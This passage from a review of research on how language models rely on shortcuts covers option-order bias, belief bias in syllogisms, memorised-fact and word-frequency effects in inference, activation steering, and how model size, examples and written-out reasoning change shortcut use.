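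*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models rarely put the right answer at D when they write multiple-choice questions, which resembles a habit of human test writers. Models behave less like humans when they take tests. Llama-30B's preference for A and Falcon's for D don't fit a hide-and-seek strategy, and Qwen3-1.7B's 56.9-point gap is far larger than any in the human studies.

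### Breaking ties and overriding answers

A student's habit of guessing C shows only that the student didn't know the answers, which is already clear from the score. It doesn't show that the student lacks the concepts in the questions. The same is true of a model that picks A when it doesn't know the answer. Position bias becomes informative about concepts when it overrides an answer that the model would otherwise get right. That result would support the competition reading.

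Ok and colleagues' results suggest that both things happen. They tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the answer options and counting the questions on which the model's chosen option changed. These were mostly close calls. When one of these questions is compared with a stable one, both picked at random, the model's top two options are closer together in the unstable question about 85% of the time.

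The researchers then combined each order with its reverse, multiplying each option's two probabilities and choosing the option with the largest product. This made the answer stable for about 16% of all questions. The stable answer was correct for 61% of these questions. Guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time, so the models often had relevant knowledge that the order had obscured. But a model that had narrowed the choice to two options and then guessed would be correct 50% of the time, so this knowledge was probably partial in many cases.

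Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, developed a way to distinguish a tie from an overridden preference when there is no answer key. It uses temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among possible answers. At temperature 0 the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, and at 1 it picks each answer in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a model's score for candidate X is 0.4 higher than for candidate Y, and being listed first adds 1.0 to a candidate's score. X leads by 1.4 when listed first and trails by 0.6 when listed second. At temperature 0, the model always picks the first candidate, just as it would if it had no preference. At temperature 1, it picks X 80% of the time when X is first and 35% when X is second. The average across the two orders is about 58%, which reveals the preference because it would be 50% without one.

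Yin and colleagues used this method on choices between CVs and between paint colours for a child's room, and found that order sometimes made models choose the option they otherwise ranked lower. The overridden preferences may have been slight, since any reliable departure from 50% counts as a preference. Models tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, which a fixed preference for one letter or position can't explain.

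A preference for one label can also look like a misunderstanding of meaning. BERT labelled nearly every pair in the HANS test "entailment", and a preference for that label would have had the same effect as the word-overlap shortcut. BERT's high accuracy on ordinary pairs counts against this explanation, since a model that strongly favoured "entailment" everywhere would have got most of the neutral and contradictory ones wrong. For a model that answers from a prompt, researchers need the same comparison, or a test with an input like "N/A", before they can attribute its errors to overlap.

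## Plausibility, remembered facts and word frequency

Some shortcuts depend on what a model learned about the world in pretraining. A model may accept an argument because its conclusion is true, or report an entailment because the hypothesis states a familiar fact or contains a more common verb. The truth of a conclusion also influences how people judge arguments, so accepting an argument for that reason, unlike preferring option A, might be a sign of humanlike reasoning.

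### Belief bias in people

"All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is a valid syllogism with a false first premise and a false conclusion. In "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form that concludes mice are insects because both need oxygen. These examples appear in Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*.

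In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether such arguments were valid. Participants accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, according to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022). They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this pattern belief bias, one of several content effects in which the subject matter of a problem changes how well people handle its logic.

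The most influential explanation of belief bias is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. According to the theory, people intuitively accept a believable conclusion and don't always correct it through analysis. Lampinen and colleagues cite an experiment in which belief bias grew when people had to respond rapidly, as the theory predicts. In the terms used for models, dual-process theory is a competition account.

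### The same problems for models and people

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and gave them to five language models and 625 people. Another 360 people attempted only the hardest task. The content of a problem could agree with common knowledge, conflict with it or consist of nonsense words.

In the easiest task, people and models chose between two ways to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then". One option followed from the premise (seas are smaller than puddles), and the other was true in reality (seas are bigger). Both groups did well, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy.

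On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument.

The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 can break it. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In the new experiment, people scored no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were usually more accurate than people and also did better on realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

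Models and people also resembled each other on individual problems. The syllogisms that people found harder tended to be harder for models too, even among problems of the same type. On the first two tasks, models were less confident about problems that people took longer to answer. This agreement is better evidence of a similar process than matching average scores, because two systems could easily show the same average bias for unrelated reasons.

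Models' errors on the Wason task also differed from people's. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made this error less often, but they more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F. Scoring the models' answers another way brought some of their error patterns closer to the human ones, so the patterns depend partly on the scoring method.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude from their results that a single network can produce both the biased and the logical behaviour that dual-process theory assigns to two systems. Given a few worked examples, one model, Chinchilla, went from strongly biased to nearly perfect on the first task. But a single network can contain two mechanisms, as the research on "not" suggests, and we can't tell from test scores whether it does.

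### Accepting what is already known

The same habit can affect ordinary inference items. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, used pairs such as the premise "Google bought YouTube" and the hypothesis "Google owns YouTube". A model might answer "entailment" because buying something makes you its owner, or because it remembers that Google owns YouTube. The researchers call this reliance on remembered facts attestation bias. They couldn't search the models' training data, so they asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true".

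In one test, researchers replaced the premise's verb with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas" / "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The premise then almost never entails the hypothesis, but GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41% of attested hypotheses and 19% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered its rates to 39% and 18%.

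About a tenth of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, so some of these answers were correct. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the names in each pair with others of the same type, so that a sentence about India exporting rice might become one about Helsinki exporting apples. This leaves the logical relation unchanged but makes it unlikely that the model has seen the statement before. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the real entailments with their original names, 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. Names therefore seem to help models recall facts, even when the inference depends only on the verbs.

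The researchers also compared items on which memory points to the right answer with items on which it points to the wrong one. They did the same for word frequency, the second bias they studied. On their scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100:

| Model | Memory helps | Memory misleads | Frequency helps | Frequency misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
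| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

When remembered facts pointed to the wrong answer, two of the three models did little better than guessing. In a smaller check that used a different measure, GPT-4 beat the random baseline by 14.8 points when remembered facts pointed to the right answer and by 5.6 points when they pointed to the wrong one.

Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only shortcuts, since both allow a model to answer without the premise. But as *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out, hypothesis-only cues come from the way people wrote a labelled dataset, whereas attestation bias comes from pretraining. Better-written test items won't remove it. In practice, if a company gives a model its staff handbook and asks about the rules, the model might accept an answer from its pretraining data that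 the handbook doesn't support.

### Going from rarer words to commoner ones

The frequency bias makes models tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise. For example, "contains" is more common than "consists chiefly of", and whiskey that consists chiefly of alcohol does contain alcohol, but the reverse inference fails. To isolate this bias, McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholders such as "person X", which left the models few memorized facts to draw on. The three models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to give a false "entailment" when word frequency favoured it.

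The rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, someone who whispers is talking, and "talk" is a more common verb than "whisper". In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) checked this in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs below them.

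Cheng and colleagues also tested newer models. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 when word frequency pointed to the right answer and 70.6 when it pointed to the wrong one. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 74.0 and 61.7. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on a set of valid inferences, Llama-3-8B's score rose to 85.2 on the first kind of item but only to 62.5 on the second. Much of what it learned was probably to favor inferences from rarer words to more common ones. Items on which frequency misleads may also be harder, which could explain part of the original gap, but it's less clear why that would prevent almost all improvement on them.

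### Measuring the effect of plausibility

The research on attestation shows that known facts influence models' answers, but not how this happens inside a network. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied the mechanism in ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They built 1,280 syllogisms by combining all 64 types of premise pair with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each combination had a "plausible" version, with a conclusion that is true in the real world, and a version with a false conclusion.

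If A is a model's accuracy on one kind of syllogism, the content effect CE is

Δ_valid = A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)

Δ_invalid = A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)

CE = ½ (Δ_valid + Δ_invalid)

A CE of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means that it fully determines the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer directly, its accuracies were:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
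|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Δ_valid is therefore 39.1 points and Δ_invalid is 30.5, which gives a CE of 0.348. With a chain of thought, the CE fell to 0.096. For direct answers, the CE ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 across the ten models.

A model that checked only whether the conclusion was plausible would get wrong every valid argument with an implausible conclusion and every invalid argument with a plausible one. Qwen2.5-32B was less accurate on these two kinds, but it still got well over half of each right, so the structure of the argument must also have affected its answers.

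The formula compares valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid ones only with invalid ones, so a general preference for answering "invalid" cancels out. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models using a simpler measure without this safeguard. They subtracted accuracy on items where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on items where the two agree, and counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of their 82 agreeing items are invalid and 58 of their 78 conflicting items are valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the agreeing items and 26% on the conflicting ones, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest reported bias, 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so most of that figure may reflect a general tendency to answer "invalid". The results for the best models are more secure, because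 Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B judged more than 99% of the syllogisms correctly, which leaves almost no room for bias.

### Two overlapping directions

To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its activations at the last token before its answer. In each layer, they computed a difference of means:

v_validity = (mean activations when the model answers "valid") − (mean activations when it answers "invalid")

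The result is a vector, a list of numbers that describes a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers grouped the arguments by the model's own answers, correct or not, to capture what the model treats as valid. They computed v_plausibility in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" true or false.

They then tested whether they could use these vectors to control the model's answers, which they call steering. If the model was about to answer "invalid", they added v_validity to its activations, and if it was about to answer "valid", they subtracted it. This reversed nearly every answer in some of the later layers but had almost no effect in the early ones. The plausibility vector controlled judgments of truth equally well.

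Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two main models, the average similarity between validity and plausibility was 0.53 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked (one passage of the paper gives 0.48 as the lower end). Validity had little similarity (−0.17 to 0.13) to two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. The second control used the same terms as the syllogisms, such as "labradors" and "dogs". The overlap between validity and plausibility therefore isn't just a result of choosing between two labels or using the same vocabulary.

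With a similarity of 0.6, a push along the plausibility direction also moves the activations 0.6 times as far along the validity direction. The bias could therefore arise because a true conclusion shifts the activations towards "true", and later layers treat part of that shift as evidence for "valid". To test this, the researchers used each vector on the other task. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where a vector from one task reversed more than three quarters of the answers on the other. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

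The overlap also helped to predict the size of the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

Among the shortcuts, plausibility is the clearest case of entanglement. The model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments along directions that partly coincide with those it uses to distinguish true from false statements. Researchers have found no component they could remove to leave a judgment of validity unaffected by plausibility. In the research on negation, by contrast, switching off attention in certain layers improved the answers, which suggests that something separable was interfering with them.

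### What the overlap doesn't explain

The researchers reduced the bias by changing the models' activations, but this barely improved Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity problems, subtracted the average over all the plausibility problems, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations while the model judged syllogisms. In the best layer for each model, this debiasing vector cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. But Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it made almost as many errors as before, though they depended less on plausibility. With a chain of thought, the same model reached 94.6%.

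The vector is also the same for every syllogism, so it doesn't directly separate plausible conclusions from implausible ones. It may work by making the model treat the problem more as a question about an argument and less as a question about a fact. If so, part of the original bias came from confusing these two tasks rather than two concepts.

Some of the overlap between "valid" and "true" might be a general signal for correctness that many judgments share, since both words are ways of calling something correct. The control concepts, "harmless" and "broader term", don't rule this out because neither means that something is correct. A control task about correct spelling or arithmetic could test this.

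The overlap also doesn't explain why a chain of thought helps. Writing out the steps greatly reduced the content effect in most models, but it didn't reliably change the similarity between the two directions. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at the models only just before the answer, so they may have missed changes that occurred while the steps were being written.

One rival account is that remembered facts compete with step-by-step inference. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports on problems that require a model to combine statements about an order, such as US states ranked by population. The stated order could match the real one or reverse it. A model can answer from its memory of the real order, or it can link the statements one by one. Models did worse when the order was reversed, and reasoning improved their accuracy on those problems. The distance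 between two items in the order helps distinguish the strategies, because items far apart are easier to compare from memory but take more steps to link. When a model overcame its prior knowledge, distant pairs became harder, as expected if it had switched from memory to linking the statements.

Competition would explain why reasoning helps, since linking statements takes steps that a direct answer leaves no room for. For syllogisms, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier work that found a three-stage reasoning circuit and additional attention heads that contaminate it with beliefs. These accounts may be compatible, because separate heads could supply the logical and factual judgments, which would then overlap in the late layers where the model forms its answer.

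### Where models are more logical than people

If models absorbed human reasoning habits wholesale, they should also have people's other biases. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on problems about causes. Each problem describes two independent causes of the same effect, much as rain and a sprinkler can both make a lawn wet. People make two well-known errors with such problems:

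- **Weak explaining away.** If the lawn is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because you no longer need it to explain the wet lawn. People lower their estimate too little.
- **Linking independent causes.** If you don't know whether the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should tell you nothing about rain. People often change their estimate anyway.

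Most of the models explained away more strongly than the students did and treated the causes as independent. A minority linked the causes as people do.

The researchers also fitted a simple formula to each set of answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if their cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the two causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. Subtracting b from the average of m₁ and m₂ shows how far a person or model relies on the stated causes alone. Most models scored higher on this measure than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1.

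This doesn't necessarily make the models better reasoners. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If the causes always work and nothing else can produce the effect, once the effect has occurred, the first cause has a probability of 100% if the second is absent and 50% if the second is present. If each cause works 80% of the time and other factors produce the effect 20% of the time, the probabilities are 81% and 54%, which are much closer. Someone who allows for an unmentioned cause, such as a leaking hose, should therefore explain away less. The problems didn't state whether to consider such causes, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the difference. The students' other error is harder to excuse in this way, unless they imagined something that influences both causes.

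In standard formal logic, "It isn't raining" entails "If it is raining, the moon is made of cheese", because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Almost nobody reasons like this in daily life. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found that reasoning models accepted nearly all inferences of this kind. Models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgment when they wrote out their steps. However, the study relied on experts in logic to decide what counts as acceptable in everyday reasoning and didn't test ordinary people.

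### Shared concept or shared text

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways in which models could have acquired people's content effects. Models may have learned them from text in which people reason badly about implausible claims. Or the bias may be useful to both people and models. People mostly deal with believable situations and models mostly predict believable text, so letting plausibility influence a judgment usually improves it. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly conjecture that the valid arguments in training data usually have true premises. Training would then do little to teach a model to distinguish validity from truth.

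Neither explanation requires models to have the human concept of validity. A model could copy human errors without the concept, or learn from its own training data that plausible conclusions tend to be correct. The mechanism behind the bias may also differ between people and models. It would come from two conflicting processes in people if dual-process theory is right, and from an overlapping representation in models if the entanglement account is right.

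The causal results suggest that models don't learn every human bias from human text. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) proposes that models should pick up biases that appear in people's writing, but not those that people acquire only through experience. In that study, models were about as biased as people on a task where the error is common in journalism. Weak explaining away may be less evident in writing, or later training may have removed it. Either way, models' belief bias doesn't show that they reason like people in general.

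The belief bias is therefore weak evidence for a humanlike concept of validity. Better evidence comes from items where judging by belief would give the wrong answer but the model still answers correctly, as Qwen2.5-32B did on most of them. Researchers could test the conjecture about training data by training otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of valid arguments from false premises. If the conjecture is right, more such arguments should reduce both the bias and the overlap between the two directions.

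## How reliance changes with size, tuning and written-out reasoning

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found that models relied less on word overlap when they were larger or fine-tuned for longer. Yuan and colleagues (2024), however, reported that larger models used shortcuts more. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the two groups scored and prompted their models.

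### The HEUR score

Bandel and colleagues tested models on items with high word overlap. The overlap shortcut gives the right answer on half of these items (the easy half) and the wrong answer on the rest (the hard half). Their score is

HEUR = accuracy on the easy half − accuracy on the hard half

A model that always follows the shortcut has a HEUR of 100. A model that never makes a mistake scores 0, but so does one that guesses at random, so a low HEUR means little without the accuracies used to compute it.

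For inference, the researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and used the lexical overlap items from HANS, the template-based test by McCoy and colleagues. They tested each model after one pass through the training data and after six. The figures are medians of six runs, in percent, and the last column is the average of the two halves:

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Easy half | Hard half | HEUR | Average |
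|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
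| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

BERT-base's HEUR fell from 93.7 to 18.5 with longer training, but nearly half of that fall came from new mistakes on the easy half, where accuracy dropped from 97.3% to 62.0%. Average accuracy across the two halves rose by only about two points and stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT-base had stopped answering "entailment" to almost everything, but it had hardly learned to tell the two halves apart.

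RoBERTa gives much better evidence that size helps. After one pass, the large version got 81.4% of the hard half right and the base version 9.7%, with no loss on the easy half. Pretraining seems to matter too. BERT-large, which is about the same size as RoBERTa-large but was pretrained for less time on much less text, scored only 27.6% on the hard half after one pass.

HEUR can also get worse when a model improves. Bandel and colleagues gave models pairs of questions such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" and asked whether they meant the same. After one pass through the training data, the large version of ELECTRA beat the base version on both the easy half (98.4% against 89.3%) and the hard half (23.9% against 17.5%). But its HEUR was higher, at 74.5 against 71.8, because it had gained more on the easy half. Even the best model got only 42.0% of the hard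 half right, so the shortcut largely remained on this task, although size and training had nearly solved HANS's overlap items.

The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, such as the few MNLI pairs on which overlap misleads. To check this, they sorted 3,000 new sentences by the probability that a group of language models assigned them. The large pretrained models were 4–8% better than the base ones at predicting the probable sentences and 15–33% better at predicting the improbable ones. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability causes a model to stop using the shortcut.

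BERT-base still fails most of HANS's hard overlap items after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, scoring 9.5% in *UNMASK* (2026). Training designed to offset automatically discovered shortcuts raised the score to 54.3%, though the result varied widely over three runs.

### Six shortcuts in chat models

Yuan and colleagues built the Shortcut Suite, which tests six cues with about 3,000 items each. Three of the six are the HANS heuristics: lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. For the others, the researchers altered ordinary MNLI pairs in ways that shouldn't change the label:

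- **Negation:** they added a true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- **Position:** they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of one of the sentences. (This has nothing to do with the order of answer options.)
- **Style:** a language model rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible.

They tested eight models from 2023, and their claim about size rests mainly on the three chat versions of Llama 2. These are the models' scores on the lexical overlap items, with the easy half first and the hard half second:

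| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76.9 / 40.0 | 99.0 / 42.2 | 66.9 / 40.7 |
| Three examples | 66.5 / 75.3 | 97.5 / 48.5 | 100.0 / 3.6 |
| Written steps | 71.2 / 46.0 | 59.7 / 74.6 | 74.4 / 69.7 |
| Written steps, three examples | 78.1 / 34.9 | 72.1 / 51.1 | 78.2 / 66.2 |

Without examples, model size made almost no difference to accuracy on the hard half. With three examples, accuracy on that half fell steeply as size increased, and the 70B model answered "entailment" nearly every time. When the examples included written-out analyses, the order reversed and the largest model did best. The claim that larger models rely more on overlap therefore holds for only one of the four prompts.

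The other two HANS heuristics don't show a steady trend either. Without examples, Llama 2 70B did best of the three models on both hard halves, and the 13B model did worst, scoring 6.0% on subsequence and 0.8% on constituent.

The Llama 3 results support the claim better. Without examples, moving from the 8B to the 70B model raised accuracy on the hard overlap items from 89.2% to 96.8%, but lowered it from 40.1% to 11.1% on the hard constituent items. The 70B model gained only about five points on the easy constituent items, so it was worse at telling the easy and hard ones apart. A larger model can thus rely less on one shortcut and more on a closely related one.

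GPT-4's results were also uneven. In 2024, without examples or written-out reasoning, it got every hard overlap item right, but only 73.5% of the hard subsequence items and 80.0% of the hard constituent items. It scored 85.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant negation.

The word "not" probably doesn't account for all of that 31-point loss, since GPT-4 also lost 18 points from padding without a negation. It did answer "contradiction" more often on the negated items, as we would expect if it used "not" as a cue. The items are also odd enough that a careful reader might hesitate to say that a remark about the Old Testament entails that green is not red, and Yuan and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

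### What examples and answer formats do

The effect of the prompt is easier to see in averages. Here are the Shortcut Suite's scores on HANS items, averaged over the eight models and the three heuristics:

| Prompt | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76.7 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Three examples | 88.8 | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| Written steps | 73.6 | 57.2 | 65.4 |
| Written steps, three examples | 81.8 | 46.4 | 64.1 |

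Adding three examples raised accuracy on the easy half by 12 points and lowered it on the hard half by 13. The models answered "entailment" more often but did not get better or worse at recognising it.

All these examples came from MNLI, where high overlap usually means entailment. Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 examples from the shortcut sets. On the hard overlap items, it scored 83.8% with no examples, 38.7% with MNLI examples and 90.3% with examples from the shortcut sets. Averaged over both halves, GPT-3.5 did better with the shortcut-set examples than with none on all three heuristics, for instance 88% against 77% on overlap. Yuan and colleagues conclude that even these better-matched examples left the model worse off than none, but that is true only of the hard halves for subsequence and constituent.

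Another study found that examples help, which may be due to where the examples came from. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. On HANS, the models did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers took their examples from the benchmarks' own data, so the HANS prompts presumably contained HANS items. A base model may also need an example just to learn to reply with a letter. Because the paper reports one overall HANS score per model, its results don't show how much of the improvement was on the hard half.

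The number of labels a model can choose from also affects its HANS scores. HANS has two labels, but the prompt that Yuan and colleagues print for a HANS item lists three. If "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, a model that guesses at random among the three will get about 33% of the easy half and 67% of the hard half right. The researchers treat 50% as chance, which would then be well below the true chance level on the hard half. A model that often answers "neutral" would also appear to resist the shortcut. Mistral-7B, which scored 53.9% on the easy overlap items and 96.2% on the hard ones, overused "neutral" on ordinary MNLI pairs.

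Training data can hide the effect of size. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights on a shortcut-prone dataset of stories about what different characters believe. The models did well on similar stories but generalised poorly to others, and the larger model lost much of its advantage. So two models of different sizes may do equally well because their training rewarded the same shortcut.

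Researchers have published few HANS scores for models from 2025 and 2026. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small chat model, when the prompt included examples. Strengthening some of the attention heads that track grammatical links between distant words raised the score to 54.9%. Both scores are close to chance, and neither shows whether the model was guessing or nearly always answering "entailment".

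*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, did best on figurative-language datasets in which the premise and hypothesis had similar wording. But those datasets also had shorter sentences, so the similar wording may not be the cause.

### Which river is longer?

A model can have the facts it needs and still answer from a shortcut. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The questions covered ten attributes, including mountain height and city population. They also asked each model for the individual figures.

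Ranking the two items by the numbers a model gave for each was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare them directly. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse than those models on the comparisons, so missing knowledge can't explain their errors.

The researchers looked for three cues:

- **Popularity:** how often people view pages about the item.
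- **Order:** which of the two items the question mentions first.
- **Co-occurrence:** how closely the item's name is associated with words such as "longest".

These cues are often right, since famous mountains tend to be tall. To separate them, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions so that each cue, and the ranking by the model's own figures, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then computed a risk ratio for each:

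RR = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

An RR of 1 means a cue has no effect. Order had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model. Its RR was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, counting whichever position the model preferred. Popularity had an RR of about 1.1 to 1.25 and co-occurrence about 1.05 to 1.15, and neither showed any sign of disappearing in larger models. The RR for a model's own figures grew with size, to around 1.5 in the largest models. For the smallest models, a simple formula that used only the cues predicted their choices better than their own figures did.

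The 32B models also used their knowledge selectively. They tended to follow their own figures when the two being compared were far apart, or when the figures were accurate and stable across prompts, and to follow the cues when the figures were unreliable. The researchers found no such pattern in the 7–8B models. They conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and heuristics, and suggest that this is a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

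But a network could produce the same pattern without choosing a strategy, by adding up all the evidence. Suppose being mentioned first adds 1 point to an item's score. A model whose knowledge favours the longer river by 3 points will always pick that river, but one whose knowledge favours it by only 0.2 will pick whichever river is mentioned first. A larger model that gives its knowledge more weight would then look selective, and a smaller one would not. Lehmann and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, which can't distinguish these explanations.

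### Should I walk to the car wash?

Another task provides more direct evidence for this kind of addition. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question that several chat assistants got wrong: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models versions of this question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance, they subtracted the model's score for "drive" from its score for "walk". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that fully accounted for the need for the car should score "drive" above "walk" for the car wash at every distance.

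In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way whether or not the trip required the car. Needing the car lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount at every distance, as if it were one more consideration to add to the distance. Six of the models recommended walking at 100 metres even when the trip required the car, and larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

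The researchers also wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp. One action respects the constraint and the other follows the cue. They define selectivity as

S = P(constraint-respecting action, constraint present) − P(same action, constraint absent)

A model that always chooses the cautious action gets every constrained scenario right but has a selectivity of 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had near-perfect accuracy when the constraint was present, but it also took the cautious action in 18% of trials when the constraint was absent, which gave it a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, the highest of the ten models. Human raters scored 0.87, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

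Testing both versions also changed how effective the prompts appeared. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of questions with hidden constraints, but it didn't improve selectivity on the paired scenarios, so it probably just made the model more cautious. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons between prompts showed an improvement.

### Base models and their tuned versions

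Instruction tuning can strengthen some shortcuts and weaken others. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions, partly on syllogisms, some about real things and some about invented ones, such as "All zint are thade". Their belief score is a model's accuracy on real-world arguments whose believability matches their validity, minus its accuracy on arguments with invented words, so a positive score means that believability helped.

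| Model | Belief score, valid arguments | Belief score, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.26 | 0.31 |

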